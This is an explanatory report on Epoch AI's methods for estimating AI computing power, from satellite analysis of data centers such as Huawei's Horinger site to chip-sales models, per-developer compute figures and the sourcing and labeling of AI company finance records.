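Epoch has also applied the method in China, where companies disclose less and which American permit databases don't cover. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's data center at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 170 MW of IT power and 81,000 H100 equivalents. Epoch counts only two of the campus's three zones because the third lacks the cooling capacity typical of AI data centers.

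Epoch used visual clues to decide which buildings were running. Satellites record different colors at slightly different moments, so a turning fan leaves colored traces in the image. Epoch saw these traces on the cooling towers of three buildings. It also saw water vapor above the towers at one of the three and cars parked outside another. For a fourth building, it relied on a local government notice that the completion filing had gone through. It allowed three more months for installing servers and projected an opening in December 2026.

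Epoch can't see the chips, so it assumes they are Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C, based on what was available at the time. It also assumes that about 76% of the racks are in use, a figure reported for the whole Horinger development area. If Huawei had filled all its racks, the site would have about 107,000 H100e.

In its November 2026 report, Epoch AI estimated that Horinger had 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2, which it then listed at 1.112 million H100e. The later figure for Colossus 2 lowers this share to 5.5%. Horinger had 18% of Colossus 2's IT power at the time of the report, so the chips account for much of the difference in computing power. Horinger's Huawei chips deliver about 480 H100e per megawatt, less than half as much as the Nvidia chips at Colossus 2 in Memphis.

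Unlike the Chinese entries in GPU Clusters, the Horinger record gives the site's name and location, dated images and published calculations, so others can check it. But it covers only one site, which isn't the largest in China. Epoch's June 2026 data put Alibaba's Zhangbei data center at about 130,000 H100e in January, 60% more than Horinger had in August.

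## Chips sold, owned and used

The AI Data Centers hub locates less than half of the world's AI computing power. To estimate the total, Epoch AI converts chip sellers' revenue into numbers of chips in its AI Chip Sales dataset. It then divides those chips among the companies that bought them in AI Chip Owners, and estimates how much computing power five leading developers have available in AI Chip Users. AI Chip Components covers the parts that go into the chips and provides a check on the sales figures.

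Epoch calculates most of these estimates by Monte Carlo simulation. A computer repeatedly picks a random value for each uncertain input, such as the price of a chip, from a range that Epoch's staff consider plausible, and calculates the result. According to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), the published estimate is the median of all the results, and the 90% interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile. The interval's reliability depends on the ranges the staff choose, which Epoch acknowledges involve some guesswork.

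### From revenue to chips

Nvidia, which sells most of the world's AI chips, reports its revenue from computing products every quarter. It came to $102.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. Epoch AI divides the revenue among chip models, mostly using what Nvidia's managers say on earnings calls, and then applies a simple formula to each model:

chips sold = revenue from the model ÷ average price

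Nvidia doesn't publish its prices, so Epoch takes them from media reports and analysts. For 2024 it assumes that an H100 brought in $25,000 to $32,000. For a GB200, counted as a single chip, it assumes $33,000 to $42,000. The ranges are wide partly because some customers buy complete servers from Nvidia, which adds revenue from parts other than the AI chips.

In late 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave sales figures that allow a rare check on Epoch's estimates. He said that Nvidia had sold 4 million Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, outside China for $100 billion, or $25,000 each. Epoch estimated Hopper revenue at $126 billion, which would buy 5 million chips at $25,000 or 4.2 million at $30,000. Its model estimated 4.3 million chips, close to Huang's number. For Blackwell, the next generation, Huang's statement implies 3 million chips, but the model estimated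 only 2.54 million. Epoch did not resolve the difference. If Huang's counts are right, the model's combined total was about 0.9 million H100e too low, since a Blackwell chip counts as roughly 2.5 H100e.

Epoch uses different evidence for each of the other chip designers.

| Designer | Main evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | Quarterly revenue, estimated prices | Average prices, split between models |
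| Google | Broadcom's revenue, estimated production costs | Google's share of the revenue, mix of TPU models |
| AMD | Data center revenue, estimated prices | AMD rarely separates AI chips from ordinary processors |
| Amazon | The company's count of Trainium2 chips | Little evidence on older and newer chips |
| Huawei | Analysts' estimates of shipments | Estimates for 2025 run from 200,000 to about 805,000 chips |
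| Cambricon | Units sold, from the annual report | Uncertain speed of the chips |

Google buys its TPUs from Broadcom, which had about $20 billion in AI chip and networking revenue in 2025. Roughly 65% came from custom accelerators, and Epoch attributes around 90% of that to Google, or about $12 billion. Epoch estimates the price of a TPU from what Broadcom pays to make it. If the newest model costs $5,000 to make and Broadcom keeps 60% of the price as gross profit, Google pays $5,000 ÷ 0.4, or $12,500. With a 50% margin, the price would be $10,000. One research firm put the price at $8,000. At that price, the same revenue would correspond to about 50% more chips than at Epoch's median price of $12,000.

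Epoch's estimate of Amazon's chips is the clearest example of an error. In January 2026, Epoch estimated that Amazon had 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, based mainly on the size of the data centers Amazon uses for Anthropic. A month later, Amazon said that 1.4 million had "landed". Epoch's estimate was 1.8 times Amazon's figure, but the error hardly affected the world total, because the extra 1.1 million chips equal only about 0.7 million H100e.

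Epoch doesn't count accelerators from Meta, Microsoft, Intel or start-ups such as Cerebras. It believes that together they make up less than 10% of the world's AI computing power.

### Wafers, packaging and memory

An AI chip needs processing dies cut from an advanced silicon wafer, stacks of high-bandwidth memory, and a packaging process called CoWoS that joins the two. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC does the packaging and makes most of the wafers. Epoch's sales figures would be too high if making that many chips took more of any of these inputs than the world produced.

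Epoch AI estimates the supply of each input separately. TSMC reports its revenue by type of wafer. In the last quarter of 2025, it earned $10.08 billion from its 5-nanometer family, which at $17,500 per wafer comes to 576,000 wafers. Epoch assumes that TSMC has 90% of the world's capacity, which puts global supply at 640,000. For packaging, Epoch draws a straight line between analysts' year-end figures, from 35,000–40,000 wafers a month in 2024 to 65,000–75,000 in 2025. For memory, it uses the supplier Micron's figure for the size of the market, $35 billion in 2025.

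Epoch estimates demand for parts by multiplying the number of chips of each model by the parts each chip needs, allowing for defects. It shifts the result eight to ten weeks earlier, because manufacturers use the parts before the chips are sold. It also adds chips that Nvidia has made but not yet sold. Nvidia's inventory was worth $21.4 billion in January 2026, and Reuters reported that it included about 700,000 H200s.

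Epoch AI found that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced wafers. If their combined shipments had been more than about 11% higher than estimated, they would have required more packaging and memory than the estimated supply. The wafer supply would have allowed about eight times as many chips, so it puts almost no limit on shipments.

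According to Epoch AI, packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, so this test is most useful for that period. Sales estimates below the limit could still be too high, because some capacity may have gone unused or to other products. The limit is also uncertain, as the analysts' packaging figures for the end of 2025 alone vary by 7% on either side of the midpoint.

### The world total

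Epoch AI's first world total, in January 2026, was more than 15 million H100e. In May, its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gave about 20 million. The May figure covers chips sold by the end of 2025, but the Nvidia data behind the January figure stopped in October, so 15 million is too low for the end of 2025.

Not all of the 20 million were running by then. About 16 million H100e were in operation at the end of 2025 if chips typically start running one quarter after their sale, or about 12 million if they take two quarters. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and later that year that it happened "within weeks". But Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) notes that chips may first spend time with a server manufacturer, and that overheating racks reportedly delayed many GB200 installations by months in early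 2025.

AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario about the near future of AI, provides a separate estimate based on the limits of the chip supply chain. It implies about 10 million H100e worldwide in March 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled during 2025, which implies about 7 million at the start of the year and, with steady growth, about 9 million by the end of March. The two estimates are close, given how fast the total was changing.

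The total has since grown a lot. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold each quarter has risen about 2.5x a year since 2024. Manufacturers sold about 4 million H100e in the last quarter of 2025. If sales kept growing at that rate, they sold about 19 million more in the first nine months of 2026, which would almost double the total.

H100e figures understate growth in the capacity to serve users, because they count only arithmetic speed. Answering users' requests also depends on memory and the connections between chips. Epoch used an index that includes both and found that capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6x in a year, compared with 2.6x for computing power alone.

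### Who owns the chips

Epoch assigns all TPUs to Google, all Trainium chips to Amazon and all Huawei chips to Chinese customers as a group. For AMD it relies mostly on estimates from 2024, which show Meta and Microsoft as the main buyers. Nvidia's chips are the hardest to divide among owners, because Nvidia sells to many companies and rarely names them.

Nvidia discloses what share of its data center revenue comes from its largest customers, usually around half. Epoch AI divides that share among individual companies using estimates by Bloomberg's analysts and the research firm Omdia. It adjusts those estimates to fit Nvidia's disclosures and the companies' capital spending.

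| Company | Share of Nvidia's data center revenue through 2024 | Share in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 21% | 21% |
| Meta | 11% | about 13% |
| Amazon | 8% | about 9% |
| Google | 8% | about 9% |
| Oracle | roughly 5% in 2024 | 7–8% |

For example, Epoch raised Meta's share from 11% to about 13%. At 11%, Nvidia chips would have taken a smaller part of Meta's capital spending in 2025 than in 2024, which Epoch considered unlikely while Meta was rapidly expanding its AI data centers. The adjustment is plausible, but it means that Meta's capital spending can no longer serve as an independent check on the result.

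Epoch bases its estimate for xAI on its existing estimates of computing power at the Colossus sites. It estimates China's Nvidia chips mainly from sales of versions made for that market and doesn't explicitly model smuggling. It groups the remaining chips under "Other", which it can't fully break down.

Epoch AI estimates that Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. An earlier Epoch AI analysis put the share at about two-thirds, up from about 60%. The five companies' share of computing power is larger than their share of Nvidia's sales because Google and Amazon also have their own chips. Google is the largest owner, with computing power equivalent to about 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, three-quarters of it in its own TPUs.

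Ownership data doesn't show where the chips are. In October 2026, Epoch AI published separate location estimates based on customs records. It estimates that 72% of computing power since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. These shares are fairly close to the 75% and 15% in the GPU Clusters dataset, despite that dataset's low coverage.

### What five developers can use

The last step is to estimate how much computing power each developer has for research, training and serving users. The table gives the estimates from Epoch AI's documentation, in millions of H100e.

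| Developer | End of 2024 | End of 2025 | 90% interval for 2025 | Main evidence for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.38 | 1.74 | 1.25–2.19 | Its own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 0.42 | 1.58 | 1.01–2.55 | Google's chips and a guess at DeepMind's share |
| Anthropic | 0.21 | 1.19 | 0.84–1.72 | OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic's power |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.61–1.64 | Meta's chips and a guess at the lab's share |
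| SpaceXAI | 0.20 | 0.64 | 0.59–0.79 | SpaceX's filings, satellite images |

The five medians for 2025 add up to about 6.1 million H100e. That is 38% of the 16 million H100e that were running, assuming installation took one quarter. Much of the rest goes to smaller developers, image and video models, and the systems that choose posts and advertisements on social media.

If the errors in the estimates for OpenAI and DeepMind are independent, the intervals imply only about a 60% chance that OpenAI had more computing power.

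The definition of a developer's computing power also affects the comparison between OpenAI and Anthropic. Cloud companies run both developers' models for their own customers. Epoch includes this capacity for Anthropic, which pays for it, and estimates it at roughly 10% of Anthropic's total. Epoch probably leaves out the capacity that Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models, which could raise OpenAI's figure by up to about 25%. With the full 25%, OpenAI would have about 2.2 million H100e, or 1.8 times as much as Anthropic instead of 1.5 times.

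The ranking may also have changed since 2025. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1 (about 280,000 H100e) and part of Colossus 2 from SpaceX. SpaceXAI, the previous user of both sites, had about 1.1 million H100e left by mid-2026 because SpaceX had enlarged Colossus 2.

### Converting OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts

OpenAI put its computing capacity at 0.2 GW for the end of 2023, 0.6 GW for the end of 2024 and about 1.9 GW for the end of 2025. To convert the last figure into H100e, Epoch AI needs to know which chips OpenAI used and how much power each one needs.

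An H100 needs about 1,275 watts, including its share of the server. Epoch multiplies this by 1.14 to cover other computing equipment, which gives 1,453 watts of IT power. A GB200 needs 2,090 watts by the same method but does the work of 2.53 H100s, so it uses 826 watts per H100e.

Epoch assumes that OpenAI's chips follow Nvidia's sales mix, because OpenAI rents mostly Nvidia chips on long contracts. At the end of 2025, that mix was about 1.48 Hopper chips for every Blackwell chip. Together, 1.48 H100s and one GB200 provide 1.48 + 2.53 = 4.01 H100e and need 1.48 × 1,453 + 2,090 = 4,240 watts. That is 1.06 kilowatts (kW) per H100e, so 1.9 GW would power 1.80 million H100e. Epoch's full model gives 1.74 million, or 1.09 kW per H100e, partly because it includes some older, less efficient A100 chips.

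The table shows what 1.9 GW would mean under other assumptions.

| Assumption | kW per H100e | H100e from 1.9 GW |
|---|---|---|
| Only GB200s | 0.83 | 2.30 million |
| Hopper and Blackwell mix | 1.06 | 1.80 million |
| Epoch's full model | 1.09 | 1.74 million |
| Only H100s | 1.45 | 1.31 million |
| Same mix, but 1.9 GW is facility power with an overhead of 1.3 | 1.37 | 1.38 million |
| Same mix, but 1.9 GW is facility power with an overhead of 1.7 | 1.80 | 1.06 million |

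OpenAI didn't say whether it meant IT power or facility power. Epoch estimates a 90% chance that it meant IT power, because companies quote that more often and because assuming facility power gives a surprisingly low result. If chips took longer to install, fewer of those running at the end of 2025 were Blackwells, so the same power supported less computing.

Epoch also estimated OpenAI's computing capacity from its reported spending on cloud services. For 2025 this gave 1.64 million H100e, with an interval of 1.14 to 2.41 million, which agrees well with the power method. For the end of 2024 it gave 506,000 H100e, about a third more than the 384,000 from the power method. Epoch prefers the power figures because OpenAI disclosed them directly for the end of each year, while spending covers the whole year.

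The conversion also fits a separate global estimate. Epoch AI calculates that all the AI chips sold by 2025 would need about 30 GW, including cooling and other overhead, or 1.5 kW for each of 20 million H100e. OpenAI's 1.09 kW, multiplied by the typical facility overhead of 1.3, comes to 1.4 kW. In January, The Decoder reported that 15 million H100e would need just over 10 GW, or only about 0.7 kW each, but that figure probably covers the chips alone, without servers or cooling.

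### Why DeepMind's range is wider

OpenAI disclosed a single figure for all the computing capacity it uses. Google has not published one for DeepMind, so Epoch AI has to multiply three uncertain numbers:

DeepMind's computing power = Google's chips × share in operation × DeepMind's share

The medians are 4.98 million H100e, 69% and 46%, which multiply to 1.58 million H100e. Epoch is fairly confident about the number of chips, with an interval of 4.25 to 5.85 million, but less so about DeepMind's share, with an interval of 32% to 67%. Assuming the other errors are independent, knowing that share exactly would narrow the range for DeepMind from 1.0–2.5 million to about 1.2–2.1 million H100e, which is about as narrow as OpenAI's in relative terms.

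Google's chief financial officer, Anat Ashkenazi, said that about half of the company's machine learning capacity would go to its cloud business in 2025. That half includes chips rented to outside customers and chips that run Gemini, DeepMind's main model, for companies. Epoch guesses that DeepMind accounts for 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half, or 46% of the total.

SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepMind's training alone took about 40% of Google's computing power. Epoch points out that this is hard to reconcile with Ashkenazi's statement, because with half of the capacity going to the cloud business, only 10% would be left for search, advertising, maps and the consumer version of Gemini.

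Epoch has the same difficulty with Meta, and its estimate for Meta has an even wider range relative to the median. Meta owned about 2.3 million H100e at the end of 2025, but it also needs chips to recommend posts and advertisements. Epoch assumes that Meta's AI lab uses about half of the company's chips in operation. It bases this assumption partly on remarks by analysts on a podcast and describes it as "vibe-sy".

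Epoch bases its estimate for Anthropic on OpenAI's statement to investors that Anthropic had 1.4 GW of capacity at the end of 2025. OpenAI is a competitor and may have reasons to give a low number, so Epoch allows for a range of 1.0 to 1.9 GW. It assumes that about half of the power goes to Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which provide fewer H100e per watt than Blackwells. Raising the Trainium2 share from 20% to 80% lowers the estimate by only 15%.

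Epoch's estimates for Amazon's data centers in Indiana and Mississippi suggest that Anthropic had 500,000 to 700,000 H100e there. Anthropic also rented Nvidia chips and TPUs, so a total above 1 million H100e is plausible. However, its reported cloud spending in 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's, even though it had about three-quarters as much power. Cheaper chips or rapid growth late in the year could explain the difference.

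SpaceXAI has the narrowest range because it used almost all of its chips at two sites that Epoch had measured. Those sites had about 554,000 H100e at the end of 2025, and Epoch adds about 61,000 for rented capacity and other sites. Most of the remaining uncertainty is whether part of the second cluster at Colossus 2 was already running. Epoch's launch announcement for the dataset gave a median of 615,000 H100e, while the documentation gives 635,000.

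### Chips sold but not located

Of the 20.2 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, Epoch could place only 5.2 million at sites in the AI Data Centers hub in March 2026, leaving 15 million unplaced.

Slow installation could explain part of the gap. If chips took six months to install instead of three, only the roughly 16 million H100e sold by the end of September 2025 would have been running in March. The gap would still be almost 11 million. Some chips may have spent even longer in storage. Others may have failed or been replaced, and Epoch's total would still include them because it is a running sum of sales since 2022. Retired chips can't account for much of the gap, though, because Epoch's growth figures imply that chipmakers sold only about 2 million H100e before 2024.

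Most of the missing chips are probably at sites that Epoch hadn't yet added. The hub's coverage rose from 26% to 44% as Epoch added sites between March and September 2026. The hub also focuses on large, recent sites, so it can miss new chips that cloud companies put into older or smaller buildings.

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's sites in Indiana and Mississippi had about 1 million Trainium2 chips at the end of 2025, or roughly three-quarters of the 1.4 million that Amazon disclosed. The gap is small because Amazon has concentrated these chips in a few new campuses. Google's TPUs and older Nvidia chips are probably spread over many more buildings.

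Errors in the estimates could also widen or narrow the gap. A single site could easily have 40% more or less computing power than Epoch estimates, though such errors partly cancel out across many sites. The Blackwell and Trainium2 cases suggest errors of about a million H100e in the sales total, far less than the 15 million that are missing.

Double counting is unlikely to have created the gap. Epoch counts a chip when the manufacturer books the revenue, so renting it out later doesn't add another one. But adding the Owners and Users datasets together would count many chips twice. For example, OpenAI uses 1.74 million H100e, but most of that capacity belongs to Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, whose chips are already in the ownership figures.

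Agreement between the datasets can also be misleading. Epoch uses its estimates for the Colossus sites to calculate both what xAI owns and what SpaceXAI uses. If its estimate of the number of chips there is wrong, all three datasets will contain the same error and still match.

### How much goes into final training runs

Developers use their chips for final training runs, other research, and serving users. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI split its computing power in 2025 about evenly between serving users and research and development, which includes training. In 2024, research and development took a larger share. Most of that share went to experiments and other research, not the final training runs of released models, and Epoch sees the same pattern at other developers. If most research and development computing still went to such work in 2025, final training runs took less than a quarter of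 OpenAI's computing power.

The largest known training run, Grok 4's, is small enough to make this plausible. OpenAI had about 900,000 H100e for research and development at the end of 2025, enough to supply Grok 4's estimated 246 million H100-hours in about 11 days. Even a run several times as large would use only a small part of a year's capacity.

Training compute is a poor measure of a developer's research effort. Two developers could use the same number of FLOP to train their models even if one ran ten times as many experiments beforehand. Training compute can also fall while total effort rises. GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, but OpenAI's total computing power grew about 4.5-fold in 2025.

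Growth in training compute can still indicate how fast a developer's total computing power is growing, if final training runs take a steady share of it. OpenAI's total computing power grew about fourfold a year from 2023 to 2025, close to the 4–5x annual growth in training compute for the largest models. But the share may not have stayed steady, because the largest known training run dates from July 2025 and developers have added many chips since.

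Computing power available for research and development would be a better measure of effort, but outsiders have good evidence of it only for OpenAI. For DeepMind, Epoch AI infers a figure on the order of 1 million H100e from an expense item in Alphabet's accounts that also includes legal costs and philanthropy.

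## How the company finance records are assembled

Epoch AI collects data on company finances in its AI Companies dataset. Some of Epoch's estimates of computing power are based on what developers spend, and forecasters also want to know whether developers can afford to keep growing. Epoch's staff calculate most of the figures for chips and data centers themselves, but for company finances they mostly record what companies announce and journalists report. Their main work is choosing the reports, rating them, and making different kinds of figures comparable.

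### The companies and the tables

The dataset covers companies for which training their own AI models is a core part of the business. It leaves out companies that build applications on other developers' models, such as Perplexity, as well as cloud companies, chip designers and data vendors. According to *AI Companies Documentation* (You, Croxton and colleagues, 2025), there are no formal selection criteria, but priority goes to companies whose general-purpose models are near the frontier or that are among the most commercially significant. Epoch AI also leaves out Alibaba, a major Chinese developer, because too little data is available. Adding up the records therefore doesn't give a total for the AI industry.

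Epoch AI collects revenue and funding data mainly on companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic that do little besides AI. Google is harder to include because it has many other sources of income. In an earlier analysis, Epoch AI estimated Google DeepMind's revenue by comparing web traffic and app data for Gemini with those for ChatGPT and Claude.

The table shows how the dataset has grown since its launch and how many of its records list more than one source.

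| Table | Records, September 2025 | Records, November 2026 | With a second source, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 7 | 11 | – |
| Revenue | 30 | 74 | 17 (23%) |
| Funding | 30 | 49 | 20 (41%) |
| Staff | 40 | 51 | 5 (10%) |
| Usage | 33 | 51 | 19 (37%) |
| Compute spending | 11 | 14 | 4 (29%) |

Revenue records have more than doubled, but Epoch AI has added only three records of compute spending in over a year. Only seven of the 11 companies in the main table have a founding date or a valuation, and some have little more than a name. Epoch AI defines the valuation column as a company's latest valuation, but its example for OpenAI lists ten values between $14 billion and $852 billion, apparently in no order. The funding table is a better source for valuations because it links each one to a particular round.

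Most records give both the date a figure describes and the date its source published it. These can be far apart. Epoch's figure of 50 million weekly ChatGPT users in March 2023 comes from a paper that OpenAI published in September 2025. A test of how well a forecaster could have done in 2023 should therefore filter records by publication date, or it will include information that nobody outside the company had at the time.

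### Putting revenue on one scale

Companies and journalists report revenue in several forms, and Epoch AI converts them all to dollars per year. If a report gives a run rate or a full year's revenue, Epoch records the number unchanged. If it gives a quarter's revenue, Epoch multiplies it by four. Other reports give annual recurring revenue, which counts only income the company expects to continue, such as subscriptions. Epoch thinks this is close to the run rate for most AI companies.

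Suppose a company's monthly revenue grows 10% a month, from $35 million in January to $100 million in December, and 5% of December's revenue comes from one-off projects. At the end of the year, the company could truthfully report any of the following figures.

| Form of the report | Calculation | Revenue per year |
|---|---|---|
| Run rate | $100 million × 12 | $1.20 billion |
| Annual recurring revenue | $95 million × 12 | $1.14 billion |
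| Quarterly revenue | $274 million × 4 | $1.09 billion |
| Full-year revenue | Sum of the 12 months | $0.75 billion |

The run rate is 60% higher than the full-year revenue, and the other two figures fall in between.

A researcher who mixes these forms can get the growth rate badly wrong. The company in the example grows 3.1x a year, but it will seem to have grown fivefold if it reports full-year revenue of $0.75 billion for one year and a run rate of $3.8 billion at the end of the next.

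Epoch makes this mistake easy because it dates full-year figures to the last day of the year. It enters OpenAI's 2022 revenue of $28 million, for instance, under 31 December. Moving such a figure to the middle of the year removes most of the error. The example company's mid-year run rate was about $0.71 billion, close to its full-year revenue. The table also records the form of each report, so researchers can compare run rates only with other run rates.

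A company's run rate can differ widely from its annual revenue. Anthropic's run rate rose from $1 billion to $9 billion during 2025, according to *An update on AI’s most important number* (You and Bye, 2026). In December, the news site The Information reported a projection that put the company's full-year revenue at about $4.5 billion.

Companies differ in what they count as revenue, and converting everything to dollars per year doesn't remove those differences. As You and Bye point out, when customers buy access to a model through a cloud company, Anthropic books the full price as revenue, while OpenAI books only its own share. This makes Anthropic's reported revenue higher relative to OpenAI's than it would be if both used the same accounting.

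Epoch AI uses the notes field to explain problems of this kind. For the end of September 2026, it records a run rate of $50 billion for OpenAI, although earlier media reports put it at nearly $70 billion. According to the note, the higher figure came from investors who tried to add cloud partners' sales, of which OpenAI receives no share. The Financial Times then published the lower figure. Epoch AI explains elsewhere that OpenAI used to receive 20% of the revenue from its models on Microsoft's cloud, but has received none since the two companies renegotiated their agreement in April 2026.

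(Epoch's documentation gives 8 September as the publication date in its example of a revenue record. If that date belongs to the $50 billion record, as the other examples do, it must be an error, because the reports that the record replaced date from 29 September.)

### What the confidence label covers

Epoch classifies each source as a company disclosure, a media report or something else, such as a third party's estimate. A company disclosure is an official statement by the company or its executives. A media report is a figure known only through journalists, who usually get it from insiders or leaked documents. If a newspaper quotes an official announcement, Epoch still counts the figure as a company disclosure.

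The confidence label depends on the source and on how specific the report is. "Confident" means an official or primary source gave a specific figure. "Likely" usually means a credible news report with insider sources, and "Uncertain" means a less credible source or a doubtful claim. In the AI Models database, "Confident" means a 90% chance that the true value is within a factor of 3 of the recorded value. The company data's labels have no numerical range, so a researcher can't calculate error bars from them.

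The label also doesn't show whether an announced plan will go ahead. On 22 September 2025, OpenAI (2025) announced a letter of intent with Nvidia, which "intends to invest up to $100 billion" in OpenAI. Nvidia would pay in stages as OpenAI brought at least 10 gigawatts of data centers with Nvidia's systems into operation. Epoch recorded $100 billion of equity funding and labeled the record Confident, as its rules require for an official announcement with a specific figure.

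Nvidia and OpenAI did not complete the deal. Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, said in December that the companies still had no definitive agreement (Fortune, 2025). In February 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters that the $100 billion "was never a commitment" (Wu, 2026). A month later he said that an investment that size was "probably not in the cards" (Bloomberg, 2026). By then Nvidia had finalized a $30 billion investment instead, CTV News reported.

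In November 2026, Epoch AI still listed the $100 billion as "Confident", though it had added a note that the deal was "likely cancelled/on hold". The note also describes Nvidia as having "agreed to invest $100B", but the companies had announced only an intention to do so.

The record's status is "late discussions", which Epoch defines as a firm intention with, for example, a settled amount. That no longer fits because the deal failed, but Epoch has no status for failed deals. The only other statuses You and colleagues list are "early discussions" and "closed".

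Epoch AI's chart of funding rounds omits the $100 billion because it shows only closed rounds. Researchers who download the data have to apply that filter themselves. If they instead add up every Confident record, their total will include $100 billion that OpenAI never received. This error is large because when the dataset was launched, Epoch AI had found nearly $100 billion in funding for all the companies in it combined.

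Epoch's funding table has columns for equity and debt but none for financial guarantees, which may matter as much to a company trying to pay for data centers. For example, Nvidia cut a guarantee for OpenAI from $250 billion to under $120 billion in August 2026, according to *Nvidia OpenAI backstop halved as 13F reveals its stakes* (Dina, 2026).

### Staff

Epoch looks for counts of full-time, permanent employees, but not all of its sources use that definition. Its figure of 52 employees for OpenAI in 2016 comes from the nonprofit's tax return, which gives the number of people employed at any time during the year. Epoch dates the figure to 31 December, though some of the 52 may have left by then. This matters little for such a small organization, but it could matter for a company with thousands of employees and high turnover.

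Staff counts are harder to compare when a company has businesses outside AI. For Google, Epoch counts the staff of Google DeepMind. This may leave out some lawyers, recruiters and other support staff, whom OpenAI's total includes, as well as people working on AI products in other Google divisions. Companies also differ in how much work they give to contractors, whom Epoch records separately.

Epoch doesn't use the staff estimates published by market research firms such as LeadiQ and RocketReach. For OpenAI, these estimates were close to media reports until the end of 2023, but about twice as high afterwards. The firms don't publish their methods, and Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, has cautioned against the higher numbers.

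The choice of source also affects growth rates. *Trends in Economic Inputs to AI*, an online analysis that uses market research estimates, puts staff growth at 2x a year for OpenAI and 2.4x for Anthropic. Media reports collected by Epoch by late 2025 imply a lower rate for OpenAI, 1.7x, and a higher one for Anthropic, 3x. Over three years, Anthropic's staff would grow 14-fold at 2.4x a year and 27-fold at 3x.

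Any statistic per employee has the same uncertainty. In May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, OpenAI had revenue of roughly $6.5 million per employee and Anthropic $14 million. Both figures were higher than for any technology company in the Forbes Global 2000, a list of the largest public companies. If OpenAI had twice as many employees as Epoch assumed, its revenue per employee would be about $3.3 million.

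### Users, messages and tokens

Of the 51 records in the usage table, 34 give the number of active users, 9 give messages per day and 12 give tokens per day. Some give more than one of these. Epoch can convert weekly or monthly totals of messages or tokens to daily averages by dividing by the number of days. It can't do this for users, because one person may use a product on several days.

Nobody can calculate a chatbot's weekly users from its daily users, or the reverse, without knowing how often people return. A chatbot with 100 users every day has 100 weekly users if the same people return each day, but 700 if each person uses it on only one day a week. Comparing one company's weekly users with another's monthly users will usually favor the company that reports monthly.

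Epoch labels its record of 50 million weekly ChatGPT users "Likely", although the figure is a company disclosure. OpenAI published it only as a point on a chart, so Epoch's staff read the value with software and rounded it to the nearest 5 million. The figure covers only the consumer versions of ChatGPT, not those OpenAI sells to organizations. Epoch's main chart shows only each company's flagship product, so it leaves out widely seen features such as the AI summaries in Google's search results.

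### Compute spending

The compute spending table has only 14 records across all companies, fewer than any other table except the list of companies. It covers yearly operating expenses, mostly what developers pay cloud companies to rent chips. It excludes the upfront cost of building data centers, so it is most useful for OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent nearly all their computing power. For a company that owns its chips, an analyst would have to estimate a comparable yearly cost from depreciation and operating expenses.

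Some records combine several kinds of spending. Epoch's $416 million figure for OpenAI in 2022 covers research, serving users and buying data. The company's projected expenses, as quoted in Epoch's note, also included $89 million for staff and $39 million for other costs, so computing and data made up about 76% of the projected total. These were projections, but Epoch records the $416 million as money OpenAI spent.

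In November 2026, Epoch AI reported that compute spending was growing 4x a year at Anthropic and 3x a year at OpenAI. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and almost $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, a yearly rate of nearly $40 billion.

The growth rate calculated from those two figures alone depends on the dates a researcher assigns to them. Counting from the middle of 2023 to the middle of the third quarter of 2026 gives growth of about 4.3x a year, close to Epoch's result. But Epoch's table dates yearly spending to the last day of the year, and a researcher who counts from 31 December 2023 to 30 September 2026 will get 5.2x a year.

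The Information's reporting implies that Anthropic spent about $6.8 billion on compute in 2025. This also fits the trend, as it means spending grew 4.0x a year from 2023 to 2025. Growth was faster from 2025 to the third quarter of 2026, at about 4.8x a year. Part of that increase could come from a difference in definitions, since the latest figure includes "infrastructure" and the 2025 figure may not.

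In September 2025, Epoch AI cited reports that OpenAI's cloud bill for the year would exceed $15 billion, around three times as much as in 2024. That increase matches the growth of 3x a year that Epoch found in November 2026, but the $15 billion was still a projection when Epoch cited it.

Developers' computing power can also grow faster than their spending if they pay less each year for the same number of operations, or more slowly if a shortage of chips drives up the price of renting them.

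### Published accounts of Chinese developers

OpenAI and Anthropic were private companies throughout 2025 and didn't have to publish detailed accounts. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, sold shares to the public in January 2026, and their listing documents break down their costs. Epoch AI compared those costs with an estimate of Anthropic's, in millions of dollars.

| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
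|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4,500 | 53 | 27 |
| Total expenses | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |
| Compute for research and development | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Compute for serving users | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 2,900, including other costs | 48 | 72 |
| Other costs | – | 86 | 48 |

Compute was the largest cost at all three companies, at 70% of expenses for Anthropic, 57% for MiniMax and 62% for Z.ai. The two Chinese companies spent a larger share of their compute budgets on research and development, 95% at Z.ai and 79% at MiniMax, compared with 60% at Anthropic, which had far more paying customers to serve.

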